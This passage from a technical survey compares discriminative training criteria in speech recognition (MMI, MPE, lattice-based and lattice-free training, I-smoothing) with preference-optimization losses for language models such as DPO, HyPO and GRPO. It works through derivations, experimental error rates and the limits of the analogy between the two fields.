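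Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from this objective. Dividing it by $\beta$ and collecting terms, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, does step by step, gives

$$\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by a factor that grows with the reward. The normaliser $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible outputs, which is far too large to compute.

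DPO avoids computing it. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, says that a person prefers the chosen output $y_c$ to the rejected output $y_r$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximise the probability of the preferences in the data. For one pair, the loss is

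$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big), \qquad \Delta = \log\pi(y_c\mid x) - \log\pi(y_r\mid x).$$

$\Delta_\theta$ is the chosen output's log probability minus the rejected output's under the model in training, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model. A training step pushes the chosen output's log probability up and the rejected one's down, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}))$, which shrinks as $\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ grows.

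Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate. In McDermott and Hazen's speech experiment, however, a linear loss that weighted all utterances equally did almost as well as the sigmoid. The results may differ because McDermott and Hazen searched for a new best competitor in every round, so a transcript dropped out of training once its score had fallen far enough. A preference dataset keeps the same rejected output throughout training, and an unweighted loss keeps pushing that output's probability down.

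### MMI with a single competitor

If the denominator contains only the correct transcript $w^*$ and one competitor $w$, the posterior of the correct transcript is

$$\frac{e^{\kappa g(w^*)}}{e^{\kappa g(w^*)} + e^{\kappa g(w)}} = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[g(w^*) - g(w)]\big).$$

The MMI loss is therefore $-\log\sigma(\kappa[g(w^*) - g(w)])$, a logistic loss on the difference between two scores. DPO replaces $g$ with the output's log probability and $\kappa$ with $\beta$. It also subtracts $\beta\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ inside the sigmoid, a term that varies by pair but stays fixed during training.

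Even the sizes of $\kappa$ and $\beta$ are similar. A typical $\kappa$ is 1/15, and Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, tried 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO's $\beta$. Both are small because they have to offset the large gaps between the log probabilities of whole sequences. For losses that divide the log probability by the output's length, Yuan, Yu and colleagues tried larger values, 2 and 10. Unlike $\kappa$, $\beta$ also controls how strongly the loss penalizes moving away from the reference model.

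The fixed constant has a partial counterpart in speech. The language model term $c\log P(w)$ in the score does not change while the acoustic model is trained, so the correct transcript's lead has a fixed part and a trained part. MMI uses the sum of the two because the recogniser will use that sum when it decodes. In preference optimization, the preferred response's lead also has a fixed part, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and a trained part, $\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. DPO's loss contains only the trained part, although the finished model generates text from the sum of both.

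Speech researchers use a milder version of this practice. Povey and Woodland trained with a unigram language model, which scores each word without regard to its neighbours, and tested with a much stronger trigram model. Heigold, Deselaers and colleagues (2008) suggest in *Modified MMI/MPE* that the weak language model approximates a margin. The language model is fixed during training, so when it is weaker, the acoustic model has to do more to separate the transcripts. DPO in effect removes the fixed part.

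If the reference model is a copy of the starting model, the relative lead is zero on every pair at the first step, so DPO gives every pair the same weight, $\beta/2$, whether the model ranks it correctly or badly wrong. Later, DPO weights each pair by how far its lead has moved since training began. MMI instead starts with large weights on utterances that the recogniser gets wrong and small weights on those it gets right.

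### The reference model as a margin

The two losses can share one formula, $\log(1 + e^{m-s})$, where $s$ is the scaled lead ($\kappa[g(w^*) - g(w)]$ or $\beta\Delta_\theta$) and $m$ is the required lead. In boosted MMI, $m = bE(w)$, so a competitor with more errors has to be further behind. In McDermott and colleagues' experiments, this margin lowered the word error rate of MMI from 32.8% to 31.1% on English lectures and from 18.7% to 18.1% on Japanese lectures.

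In DPO, $m = \beta\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the required lead depends on the reference model's probabilities, not on how good or bad the rejected output is. If the chosen output led by 20 under the reference model, it must lead by more than 20 to count as an improvement. If it trailed by 20, $m$ is negative, and the training signal starts to weaken while the chosen output is still well behind.

Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. In their example, $\beta = 1$ and the chosen output trails by 3 under the reference model but now trails by 1. DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.12 (leaving out the factor $\beta$), while a loss without a reference model would give it 0.73. The effect depends heavily on $\beta$. With the same leads and $\beta = 0.1$, the weights would be nearly equal, at 0.45 and 0.52. For long responses the leads can be much larger. If they were 20 times as large,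 with $\beta$ still at 0.1, the weights would be 0.02 and 0.88.

Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues computed $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the training pairs in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset of about 61,000 examples, under three versions of Llama-3-8B. The rejected output scored higher in about 45% of pairs even under the best version, which had already been trained on preferences with SimPO. A better reference model therefore reduces the number of such pairs but does not eliminate them.

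As a remedy, HyPO replaces $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with $\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The required lead is then never negative, as in boosted MMI, and the loss is unchanged for pairs on which the reference model favoured the chosen output. With identical settings, the HyPO model gave the chosen output the higher probability in 60.4% of held-out pairs, against 55.9% for the DPO model. A GPT-4 judge preferred the HyPO model's responses to the DPO model's in 55.9% of comparisons.

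The headline average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on two benchmarks overstates the effect of clipping, because the full method also uses a reference model already trained with SimPO and raises the required lead by a constant of 10. On the Llama-3 models, the full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points in win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares responses with GPT-4's. Without the two additions, the gain was about 4.7 points, so clipping accounts for roughly half of the full method's gain.

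It is also debatable whether DPO's behaviour on these pairs is a fault. Under the optimal model $\pi^*$, the chosen output's lead is $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + (r_c - r_r)/\beta$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the two rewards. Suppose the chosen output trails by 5 under the reference model, $\beta = 0.1$, and people prefer it only 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. The optimal lead is then −5 + 2 = −3. Under the KL-constrained objective, the rejected output should therefore remain more probable, because the preference is too weak to justify moving further from the reference model.

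The order of two particular outputs also matters less in a language model than in a recogniser. A recogniser outputs its top-scoring transcript, so a change in ranking can correct an error. Language models often sample their responses token by token, as in Yuan and colleagues' AlpacaEval tests, and rarely produce either output of a training pair word for word.

Clipping is also risky when labels are wrong, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. If the annotator mislabeled a pair that the reference model ranked correctly, HyPO pushes the policy harder in the wrong direction than DPO does. MMI has a similar weakness on mistranscribed utterances.

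### Sigmoid, hinge and list-wise losses

Let $z = s - m$ be the amount by which the scaled lead exceeds the required lead. The main pairwise losses differ in how the push on the chosen output depends on $z$.

| Shape | Loss | Strength of the push | Speech criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | $\sigma(-z)$ | MMI with one competitor |
| Sigmoid | $\sigma(-z)$ | $\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$ | MCE with the best competitor |
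| Hinge | $\max(0,-z)$ | 1 if $z<0$, otherwise 0 | Large-margin training |

DPO, HyPO and SimPO all use a logistic loss. SimPO scores each response by its average log probability per token and requires the same margin for every pair.

The sigmoid in MCE protects speech training from wrong transcripts, but a preference loss with a sigmoid would not automatically have the same protection. If it keeps DPO's reference term, every pair, including the mislabelled ones, starts at $z = 0$, where the gradient is largest. A mislabelled pair's gradient then shrinks only if training on the other pairs drives its $z$ far below zero. A sigmoid of the absolute lead would give suspicious pairs less weight from the start, as MCE does, but it would also give less weight to correctly labelled pairs that the model ranks very badly. FocalPO, a variant in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, is closer to MCE than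 DPO is, because it adds a factor that favours pairs the model already ranks correctly.

SLiC-HF, which Lambert notes came out before DPO, uses a hinge loss. Boosted MMI is a smooth version of a hinge loss, and Heigold and colleagues show that as $\kappa$ grows, margin-based MMI (divided by $\kappa$) approaches the hinge loss on the competitor that comes closest to winning. Logistic and hinge losses therefore differ mainly in smoothness, although a hinge loss has zero gradient once the chosen output has the required lead. Both losses are unbounded, so one very bad example can dominate the total. Heigold and colleagues contrast this with MPE, whose loss on any utterance cannot exceed the number of possible errors.

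Losses on lists of outputs correspond to MMI with several competitors. Rafailov and colleagues extend DPO to rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, under which output 1 comes first with probability $e^{r_1}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$, which has the form of an MMI posterior. The same formula gives the probability of the output in each later place, with the outputs already ranked left out of the sum. Lambert reports that practitioners use the ranking version far less than the pairwise one.

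The closest relative of the original MMI is the method in Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*. It needs no preference labels. It treats the answer in the dataset, $y^*$, as correct and minimises

$$-\tau\log\frac{e^{s(y^*)/\tau}}{\sum_{y} e^{s(y)/\tau}},$$

where $s(y)$ is now the output's log probability and the sum runs over all possible texts. The temperature $\tau$ corresponds to $1/\kappa$.

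Without a lattice, the researchers have to estimate the denominator from samples. They draw outputs from the original model and divide each sample's contribution by its probability of being drawn. In some experiments, they also instruct the model to be an unhelpful assistant when drawing these samples. They keep a running average of the estimate for each prompt, because estimates from a few samples at a time gave much worse results.

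An average of pairwise logistic losses gives more weight to high-scoring competitors, so Guo and colleagues go too far when they argue that their loss does this and the average does not. Suppose one competitor scores 2 above the correct answer and another scores 2 below it, with $\tau = \beta = 1$. The average gives them weights of 0.44 and 0.06, a ratio of about 7, while MMI gives them 0.87 and 0.02, a ratio of about 55. Under MMI the competitors share one total, so a strong one takes weight away from the rest.

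DFT2, a version of the method that takes less compute, uses log probabilities per token and leaves out the correction for sampling. Its denominator contains only the sampled competitors, so the gradient on the correct answer's score stays the same however far ahead that answer is. In MMI, the denominator also includes the correct transcript, so the gradient shrinks as the transcript gets further ahead.

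### Expected accuracy and policy gradients

MPE corresponds to a different group of preference methods, those that use reinforcement learning. These methods maximise the expected reward $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)R(y)$, and the policy gradient, the standard formula for its gradient, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(R(y) - b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The baseline $b$ can be any constant without changing the expected value. Researchers often use the mean reward, which makes estimates from samples less noisy.

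MPE maximises the expected accuracy $\sum_w P_\kappa(w)A(w)$, so accuracy is the reward and the posterior distribution over transcripts is the policy. Since $\nabla\log P_\kappa(w) = \kappa\big(\nabla g(w) - \sum_v P_\kappa(v)\nabla g(v)\big)$, the policy gradient becomes

$$\kappa\sum_w P_\kappa(w)\,\big(A(w) - \bar{A}\big)\,\nabla g(w),$$

whatever the value of $b$. This is exactly the MPE gradient. Povey and Woodland did not have to choose the mean as a baseline, because it appears when one differentiates the denominator.

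GRPO, which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024, uses a similar rule. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt, computes a reward for each output, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes outputs with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

Unlike MPE, GRPO gives each sample equal weight. MPE sums over all paths in a lattice and weights each by its posterior, while in GRPO a probable output counts more because it is sampled more often. In the earlier example, the transcripts had posteriors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and 3, 2 and 1 correct words. If ten samples happened to match these proportions, the average pushes before the division would be +0.35, −0.09 and −0.26, as in MPE. In a smaller group, an improbable output will often be missing.

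Dividing by the standard deviation, here 0.78, enlarges the pushes to +0.45, −0.12 and −0.33. The division matters more when it changes the balance between prompts. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the model answers correctly with probability $p$. Without the division, the push on the correct answers is $p(1-p)$, the same as in MCE with slope 1 and all competitors. With the division, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For $p = 0.001$, this raises the push from 0.001 to about 0.03, which is also the value for Macherey's diversity index with $\rho = 0.5$. On very hard prompts, GRPO therefore falls between MCE and MMI in principle. In practice, at this $p$, a group of eight samples would contain a correct answer less than 1% of the time, and a group with only wrong answers gives no push.

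GRPO also clips its updates. It can take several gradient steps on the same samples, and once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion in the direction the reward favours, that token stops contributing to the gradient. The MPE objective has no clipping, and the nearest equivalent in speech recognition is the constant $D$ in the Gaussian update, which keeps each new mean close to the old one.

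### Where the correspondence fails

A preference is relative, so both outputs in a pair may be good or both may be bad. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. For example, if the rewards for both answers to a question fell by ten points, the preference data would look the same. MPE and boosted MMI use error counts, which have a fixed zero, so they can distinguish an output with a few errors from one with many, which a single preference label cannot do.

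The preference may also be weak. With one label per pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the preferred output's relative lead grows, whether 55% or 99% of people would have agreed with the annotator. This is harmless when the correct output is certain, as it nearly always is in speech, but it can exaggerate a weak preference. The Bradley–Terry model recovers the true strength of a preference only if similar pairs carry conflicting labels and the trained model cannot memorise each label.

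The argument from misspecification only partly carries over to language models. MMI improved on likelihood training because it used the probability of the words given the audio instead of the probability of the audio given the words. A language model already learns the probability of the output given the prompt. If the denominator in the loss of Guo and colleagues covers all outputs and there is no scaling ($\tau = 1$), the denominator is the sum of their probabilities, which is one. MMI for a language model then reduces to $-\log\pi(y^*\mid x)$, the loss for supervised fine-tuning.

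This weakens Guo and colleagues' motivating example, in which a good and a bad answer to whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger differ only in the last token. Fine-tuning may leave the wrong token with a high probability, as they point out, but the two tokens' probabilities at that position sum to at most 1, so raising the right one to 0.95 leaves the wrong one with at most 0.05.

A better argument for going beyond likelihood is that the training text may be a poor target. Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people believe. Even a perfect model of human text would repeat it in about half of its answers on the subject, which is not the behaviour we want. Speech recognition had a different problem, because the transcripts were right but the HMM was a poor model of the audio.

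The last difference is the size of the denominator. A lattice contains many competitors, and if any of them gains on the correct transcript, the MMI loss rises. DPO compares only two outputs. The cancellation of $Z(x)$ saves it from computing a sum over all outputs, but also removes the only term that linked the pair to the others. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected outputs log probabilities of −40 and −35. Moving them to −30 and −35 gives the same DPO loss as moving them to −60 and −65, because the chosen output leads by 5 in both cases. In the second case both outputs have become far less probable, a pattern that Lambert describes as a core issue with DPO. The probability they lose must go to outputs outside the pair, and the loss does not depend on the quality of those outputs.

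## Speech experiments on the choice of competitors

Unlike a preference dataset, which supplies a rejected output for every prompt, a speech corpus contains only audio and correct transcripts, so speech researchers have to generate the competitors. They have compared competitors generated with weak and strong language models, and with older and newer recognisers. They have also compared fresh lattices with reused ones, and separate lattices for each utterance with a single graph that serves them all.

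### How a denominator lattice is made

To make a lattice, the decoder processes the training audio and keeps every transcript whose score is within a set distance of the best. In *Large Scale Discriminative Training for Speech Recognition*, Woodland and Povey did this decoding with a bigram language model, which predicts each word from the one before.

The decoder merges partial transcripts that have reached the same moment in the audio. It can do this without error only if the earlier words no longer affect the score of what follows. Under a bigram model, "I have it" and "I move it" can share a node, because the probability of the next word depends only on "it". Under a trigram model, that probability also depends on "have" or "move", so the decoder has to keep the two transcripts separate for one more word.

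A program then marks the phones on each arc and attaches the language model probabilities for training, which may come from a different language model than the one used in decoding. From then on the paths stay fixed, but every training pass recomputes their acoustic scores with the current model. In Woodland and Povey's experiments, one pass over 265 hours of recordings took about as long as the recordings themselves, or 11 days on one machine.

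Merging makes the denominator practical to compute. In the small lattice from earlier, I → {have | move} → it → {very | veal} → {often | fine | fast}, each arc has a weight equal to the exponential of its scaled score. Suppose the weights are 3 for "have", 1 for "move", 2 for "very", 1 for "veal", 4 for "often", and 1 for every other word. A transcript's weight is the product of the weights along its path, so the denominator is a sum of 12 products. Because the paths share nodes, this sum factors into (3 + 1) × (2 + 1) × (4 + 1 + 1) = 72.

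The forward pass works from left to right and stores at each node the total weight of all paths to it: 1, 4, 4, 12 and 72. The backward pass does the same from the other end. To get the posterior of "very", the program multiplies the total before it by its own weight and the total after it, then divides by the denominator: 4 × 2 × 6 / 72 = 2/3. The work grows only with the number of arcs. Twenty positions with three alternatives each need 60 arcs but represent 3.5 billion transcripts. Real lattices are less regular. *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training* gives an example with 6,974 nodes and 211,846 arcs for 7.5 seconds of speech.

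If a network's predictions depend on all its previous output, partial transcripts can never be merged exactly. Michel (2026), in *Language Model Integration Into Acoustic Model Training*, merged them anyway, treating partial transcripts as equivalent if their last token matched. Keeping eight partial transcripts at a time, the search then covered about $10^{13}$ complete ones, but the WER on difficult audiobook recordings was 6.2%, compared with 5.8% with a plain list of eight transcripts. In a network whose predictions depended on only the last five tokens, merging was almost exact, and the larger set of competitors lowered the WER from 6.4% to 6.2%. More competitors therefore helped a little when their scores were accurate, but not enough to make up for inaccurate scores.

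### Weak language models and scaled scores

A good language model can hide an acoustic model's mistakes during training. Suppose the acoustic model gives a wrong word a scaled log score 1 higher than the right word, while the trigram model makes the right word 100 times as probable. The correct transcript then has a posterior of 97%, and MMI training does little to correct the acoustic error. If a unigram model makes the right word only twice as probable, the posterior falls to 42% and the correction is about 20 times as strong. Michel calls this the covering hypothesis and traces it to *Interdependence of Language Models and Discriminative Training* by Schlüter, Müller and colleagues (1999). According to Woodland and Povey, Schlüter and colleagues found that training with a unigram model lowered test error even when the recogniser later used a bigram or trigram model. The competitors still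 came from lattices made with a trigram model, so the unigram model could reweight them but not add new ones.

Scaling down the acoustic scores also gives more competitors a noticeable weight. Woodland and Povey compared this with scaling up the language model instead, which corresponds to $\kappa = 1$ in the earlier formulas. Both settings rank the transcripts identically, so the choice between them does not affect ordinary decoding, but it did affect training. On 18 hours of telephone speech, two passes of MMI lowered the WER from 50.6% to 49.9% with scaled-down acoustic scores, but raised it to 51.3% with a scaled-up language model.

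Woodland and Povey counted the HMM states with a denominator posterior above 1% in each frame. The average was 8.2 with acoustic scaling and 1.6 without it, so without scaling very few competitors affected the updates.

The choice of language model mattered less. In a smaller system that started at a word error rate of 51.5%, MMI training reached 49.8% with a bigram model and 49.6% with a unigram model. A difference of 0.2 points on 20 sides of telephone conversations is weak evidence on its own. Woodland and Povey also report that the unigram model helped more when they left out acoustic scaling, as one would expect if the two techniques have much the same effect.

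In the 265-hour experiments, MMI training lowered the WER from 44.4% to 41.8% on one test set and from 45.6% to 42.9% on another. These results showed that discriminative training could improve even the best large models, although many researchers had believed it was useful mainly for making small models competitive. Woodland and Povey did not repeat the comparisons of language models and scales on the 265-hour set, so their direct evidence for both techniques comes from 18 hours of speech.

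The constraints can also be too weak. In an earlier method, frame discrimination, Povey and Woodland dropped the dictionary and the word-level language model from the denominator and let every Gaussian compete in every frame. This worked at least as well as MMI on one task, but in another experiment, on broadcast news, it did not improve on maximum likelihood. Woodland and Povey suggest that the method may train the model to avoid confusions that never occur in practice.

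Neural recognisers inherited the unigram recipe, and *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training* still recommends it. Michel, Schlüter and Ney (2019), in *Comparison of Lattice-Free and Lattice-Based Sequence Discriminative Training Criteria for LVCSR*, tested it on a network that reads the whole utterance in both directions. They used 300 hours of telephone speech from the Switchboard corpus and 250 hours of broadcasts and podcasts from the Quaero project. These are the error rates after MMI training with lattices:

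| Language model in training | Switchboard WER | Quaero WER |
|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy training only) | 14.4% | 14.2% |
| Unigram | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Bigram | not reported | 13.4% |
| 4-gram | 14.3% | 13.9% |

On Quaero a fairly weak language model was best, but on Switchboard MMI training with the unigram model made the recogniser worse. When Michel and colleagues kept the 4-gram lattices for Switchboard and changed only the arc probabilities to unigram ones, the WER rose from 14.3% to 15.4%. The candidates were the same in both runs, so the damage came from the unigram probabilities.

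Experiments with recognisers that output text token by token provide more evidence against the old recipe. In Michel's experiments, the WER fell from 6.5% to 6.0% with a bigram language model in training and to 5.8% with one that used all the previous words. *Investigating the Effect of Language Models in Sequence Discriminative Training* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison for neural transducers, which emit symbols as they move through the audio. Michel reports that limiting the context hurt results there too.

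These newer networks learn something about word order from their training transcripts, which gives them an internal language model. Michel found that most of the benefit of adding a language model during training came from suppressing this internal one. A Gaussian model of single frames has no internal language model to suppress, which may be why a weak language model worked better with it.

### Lattices from older and newer models

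The lattices can come from any recogniser, not only the one in training. Su, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Error Back Propagation For Sequence Training Of Context-Dependent Deep Networks*, tested how much this matters on about 300 hours of Switchboard. They had an older Gaussian model, a neural network trained with cross-entropy on frame labels from that Gaussian model, and a refined network that had continued cross-entropy training on labels from the first network. The textbook chapter tabulates their results:

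| Starting network | Source of the lattices | WER after discriminative training |
|---|---|---|
| First network (16.2%) | Gaussian model | 15.8% |
| First network (16.2%) | First network | 14.1% |
| Refined network (15.6%) | First network | 13.7% |
| Refined network (15.6%) | Refined network | 13.5% |

Training the same starting network with lattices from the Gaussian model reduced the WER by 0.4 points, while training with the network's own lattices reduced it by 2.1 points. The Gaussian model was also a worse recogniser, so the lattices differed in quality as well as origin, and the result does not establish that a model learns most from its own errors. The Gaussian model's lattices may have lacked the competitors that are hard for a strong network to reject, or placed the word boundaries badly.

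A rough calculation suggests that the quality of the model that generated the lattices could explain the result on its own. *Sequence-discriminative training of deep neural networks* (Veselý, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2013) reports error rates for a similar system on Switchboard. The Gaussian models had error rates of 21.2% and 18.6%, depending on their training, and the cross-entropy network had 14.2%. If the gap was similar for Su and colleagues, lattices from a model that was 4.4 to 7.0 points better improved the final result by 1.7 points, or 0.24 to 0.39 for each point of quality. The refined network was 0.6 points better than the first, and switching to its lattices gained 0.2 points, or 0.33 per point, which is within that range. The calculation combines two systems and relies on a very small difference, so it does not rule out a separate benefit from a model's own errors, but it does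 show that the table gives no clear evidence of one.

Part of the total improvement also came from better frame labels, not from the choice of competitors. These labels alone had already lowered the refined network's error rate from 16.2% to 15.6%. Veselý and colleagues found that relabelling the frames and repeating cross-entropy training accounted for about half of the gain they had first attributed to MMI.

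### Reusing and refreshing lattices

Woodland and Povey generated new lattices after the first pass of MMI training on their 18-hour set. Even though the model had changed noticeably by then, with its WER on the training data falling from 24.6% to 16.8%, the new lattices were no better for further training than the old ones. They therefore went back to generating lattices only once.

Veselý and colleagues repeated the test with neural networks and 110 hours of speech. Generating new lattices after the first pass gave a small gain, but doing so again after the second pass gave none. By contrast, the textbook chapter recommends generating new lattices and frame labels after each pass for further improvement, but its only figures on the source of lattices come from Su and colleagues.

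Old lattices probably stay useful for so long because only their list of paths is old. If a competitor's posterior is 1% when training starts and the model later raises it to 30%, the next pass will push that competitor down with the new weight, even though the lattice file has not changed. In reinforcement learning terms, the weights are on-policy, meaning they come from the current model, while the candidates come from an earlier version. Refreshing the lattice helps only if an important competitor was missing from it.

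The model also changes very little in this kind of training. In one of Woodland and Povey's MMI systems, 90% of the Gaussian means ended up within a quarter of a standard deviation of their maximum likelihood values. Their systems generally performed best after two passes, so new competitors had little time to appear.

The timing in a lattice can also become outdated. Because the decoder tries several start and end times for each word, an unprocessed lattice may contain many paths for one transcript. A common procedure keeps only the alignment that the cross-entropy model scored highest for each transcript. After some discriminative training, another alignment of the same words may score higher, but the lattice no longer contains it.

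At Apple, Haider, Ng and colleagues (2022) kept the duplicates in the stored lattice and let the current model choose each competitor's best alignment during training (*A Treatise on FST Lattice Based MMI Training*). This made the lattices about five times as large. With 18,000 hours of Mandarin, the new method beat standard MMI on all four test sets. It lowered the error rate from 7.37% to 7.20% on one set of voice assistant requests and from 6.57% to 6.29% on one set of dictation. With 2,800 hours of British English, the WER fell from 6.16% to 6.02% on assistant requests and from 6.57% to 6.53% on dictation.

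Haider and colleagues justify the method with a bound. A competitor's total probability is at most the probability of its best alignment times the number of alignments, so lowering the probability of the best alignment also lowers the bound on the total. The bound is loose because a long utterance has very many alignments, and the error rates are more convincing evidence for the method than the proof.

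In experiments by Haider and colleagues, updating the competitors with the current model helped, but using it to repeatedly realign the correct transcript raised the WER on British dictation from 6.57% to 7.26%. They argue that a fixed alignment gives training a steady target, whereas raising the probability of a newly chosen alignment may lower that of the previous one.

### One graph for every utterance

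In *Purely sequence-trained neural networks for ASR based on lattice-free MMI*, Povey, Peddinti and colleagues (2016) built a single denominator graph of phone sequences and summed over all its paths on a graphics processor. This method does not use an earlier recogniser to choose which competitors to include.

A 4-gram model of phones, estimated from the training data, replaced the word-level language model because a graph of all word sequences would have been too slow. The phone model allows any string of phones whose three-phone sequences all occur in the training data, including strings that spell no word. For Switchboard, expanding the phones into HMM states and repeatedly merging equivalent parts of the graph left about 24,000 states and 220,000 transitions.

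They also shortened the computation by having the network produce an output every 30 milliseconds instead of every 10 and by training on pieces of about 1.5 seconds. Each piece then has 50 steps, and a forward pass through the graph involves about 11 million transitions. A graphics processor can manage this, and computing the denominator took less than a fifth of the training time. The correct transcript has its own small graph, in which each phone may start or end up to 50 milliseconds from its position in an earlier alignment.

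On 300 hours of Switchboard, the WER was 18.2% after cross-entropy training, 16.9% after further training with sMBR on lattices, and 15.5% with lattice-free MMI from a random start. With 2,100 hours of telephone speech, the WER was 14.5% with sMBR and 13.3% with lattice-free MMI. On a set of recorded talks, the two methods were almost equal, at 11.3% and 11.2%.

The new set of competitors can't be credited with the whole difference, because lattice-free training also used a lower frame rate, a simpler HMM, no acoustic scaling, three added regularisers, and MMI instead of sMBR as the criterion. Its 15.5% also came from a deeper network than the 16.9% for sMBR. With a smaller version of the network from the sMBR run, lattice-free MMI reached 16.1%, which reduces its advantage from 1.4 points to 0.8.

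The gain over cross-entropy also depended on the type of network. It was 2.7 points for networks that process a limited stretch of audio, but only 0.4 points for a recurrent network that processes the audio in both directions. A further round of lattice-based sMBR after lattice-free MMI still lowered the error rate from 15.5% to 15.1%. That round changed both the competitors and the criterion, so it is unclear which change helped.

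### The same language model with and without lattices

Michel and colleagues designed their 2019 study to remove many of these differences. They used a unigram model of words in both the lattice-based and the lattice-free system, kept the usual three-state HMM and whole utterances, and started both from the same cross-entropy network. The full word graph had 660,000 transitions for Switchboard and 1.25 million for Quaero, making it much larger than the phone graph. To fit the computation into memory, they stored the forward totals only at intervals and recalculated the rest during the backward pass.

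Lattice-free MMI brought no clear gain over the best lattice-based MMI. On Quaero, both had error rates of 13.8% on the development set and 10.3% on the test set. On Switchboard, lattice-free MMI had an error rate of 14.2%, compared with 14.3% for lattices with a 4-gram language model and 15.2% for the matching unigram lattices. With sMBR, lattices gave lower error rates on both corpora when each lattice system used its best language model, at 13.9% compared with 14.3% on Switchboard and 13.2% compared with 13.8% on Quaero.

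The runs still differed in acoustic scale, because the usual setting of 0.1 failed without lattices. At that scale, the model assigned more and more frames to silence as training went on, and lattice-free MMI had a WER of 26.0%, compared with 14.2% at a scale of 1.

A calculation suggests why scaling has such different effects. Suppose a graph contains one good path and a million nonsensical ones, each with a log score 100 lower. At a scale of 1, each bad path has $e^{-100}$ times the good path's weight, and all of them together are negligible. At a scale of 0.1, each has $e^{-10}$ times the good path's weight, and together they outweigh it by about 45 to 1. A lattice has already excluded such paths, so scaling down the scores spreads the weight only among plausible transcripts. The success of scaled-down scores in Woodland and Povey's experiments thus depended on the earlier pruning.

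The parity in Michel and colleagues' MMI results makes it unlikely that lattices were limiting MMI's performance on these tasks. It doesn't show whether a model benefits specifically from training against its own errors, because both systems used the current model to weight the competitors. A direct test would take two recognisers with equal error rates but different mistakes and train each on its own lattices and on the other's, but none of these experiments did this. The neural network studies also report only one error rate for each setting, without the variation across repeated runs. The 1.7-point difference between Su and colleagues' lattice sources is probably too large to be chance, but the 0.2-point difference from refreshing the lattices could be.

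## Speech experiments on overfitting and smoothing

In 2002, Povey and Woodland trained a recogniser with MPE on 68 hours of telephone speech. Over eight passes, the training criterion, expected phone accuracy, rose from 0.66 to 0.80, but the WER on new conversations also rose, from 46.6% to 50.7%. They repeated the training with I-smoothing, which mixes likelihood statistics into the updates. The criterion ended at about the same value, but the test WER fell to 43.1%. In the table, $\tau$ is the amount of smoothing.

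| Training | MPE criterion | Training speech, unigram lattices | Training speech, bigram decoding | Test WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.66 | 41.8% | 26.3% | 46.6% |
| MPE, τ = 0 | 0.80 | 28.5% | 25.5% | 50.7% |
| MPE, τ = 25 | 0.81 | 26.2% | 20.0% | 43.1% |
| MPE, τ = 50 | 0.79 | 27.9% | 20.6% | 43.1% |
| MPE, τ = 100 | 0.77 | 29.9% | 21.6% | 43.3% |

The unsmoothed MPE model had learned to pick the right transcript from one set of competitors under one language model, rather than simply memorising the training recordings. On the unigram lattices from training, its WER on a sample of those recordings fell by almost a third. When the recogniser decoded the same recordings afresh with a bigram language model, the WER barely improved, while MMI without smoothing lowered it to 18.6%.

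### Mixing in the likelihood

MMI overfits more slowly than this. In Woodland and Povey's experiments, test error was usually lowest after two passes and then rose slowly. Smaller steps made over-training less likely, but the criterion also ended lower. They write that the underlying problem is that test accuracy deteriorates once the criterion improves past a certain point. Engineers can stop training before that point, but they need held-out speech to find it.

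The H-criterion changes the objective instead. It goes back to Gopalakrishnan, Kanevsky and colleagues (1988), in *Decoder selection based on cross-entropies*, who examined weighted sums of the log-likelihoods of the words, the audio and the two together. In its usual form it is a fixed mixture,

$$F_H = h\,F_{\mathrm{MMI}} + (1-h)\,F_{\mathrm{ML}},$$

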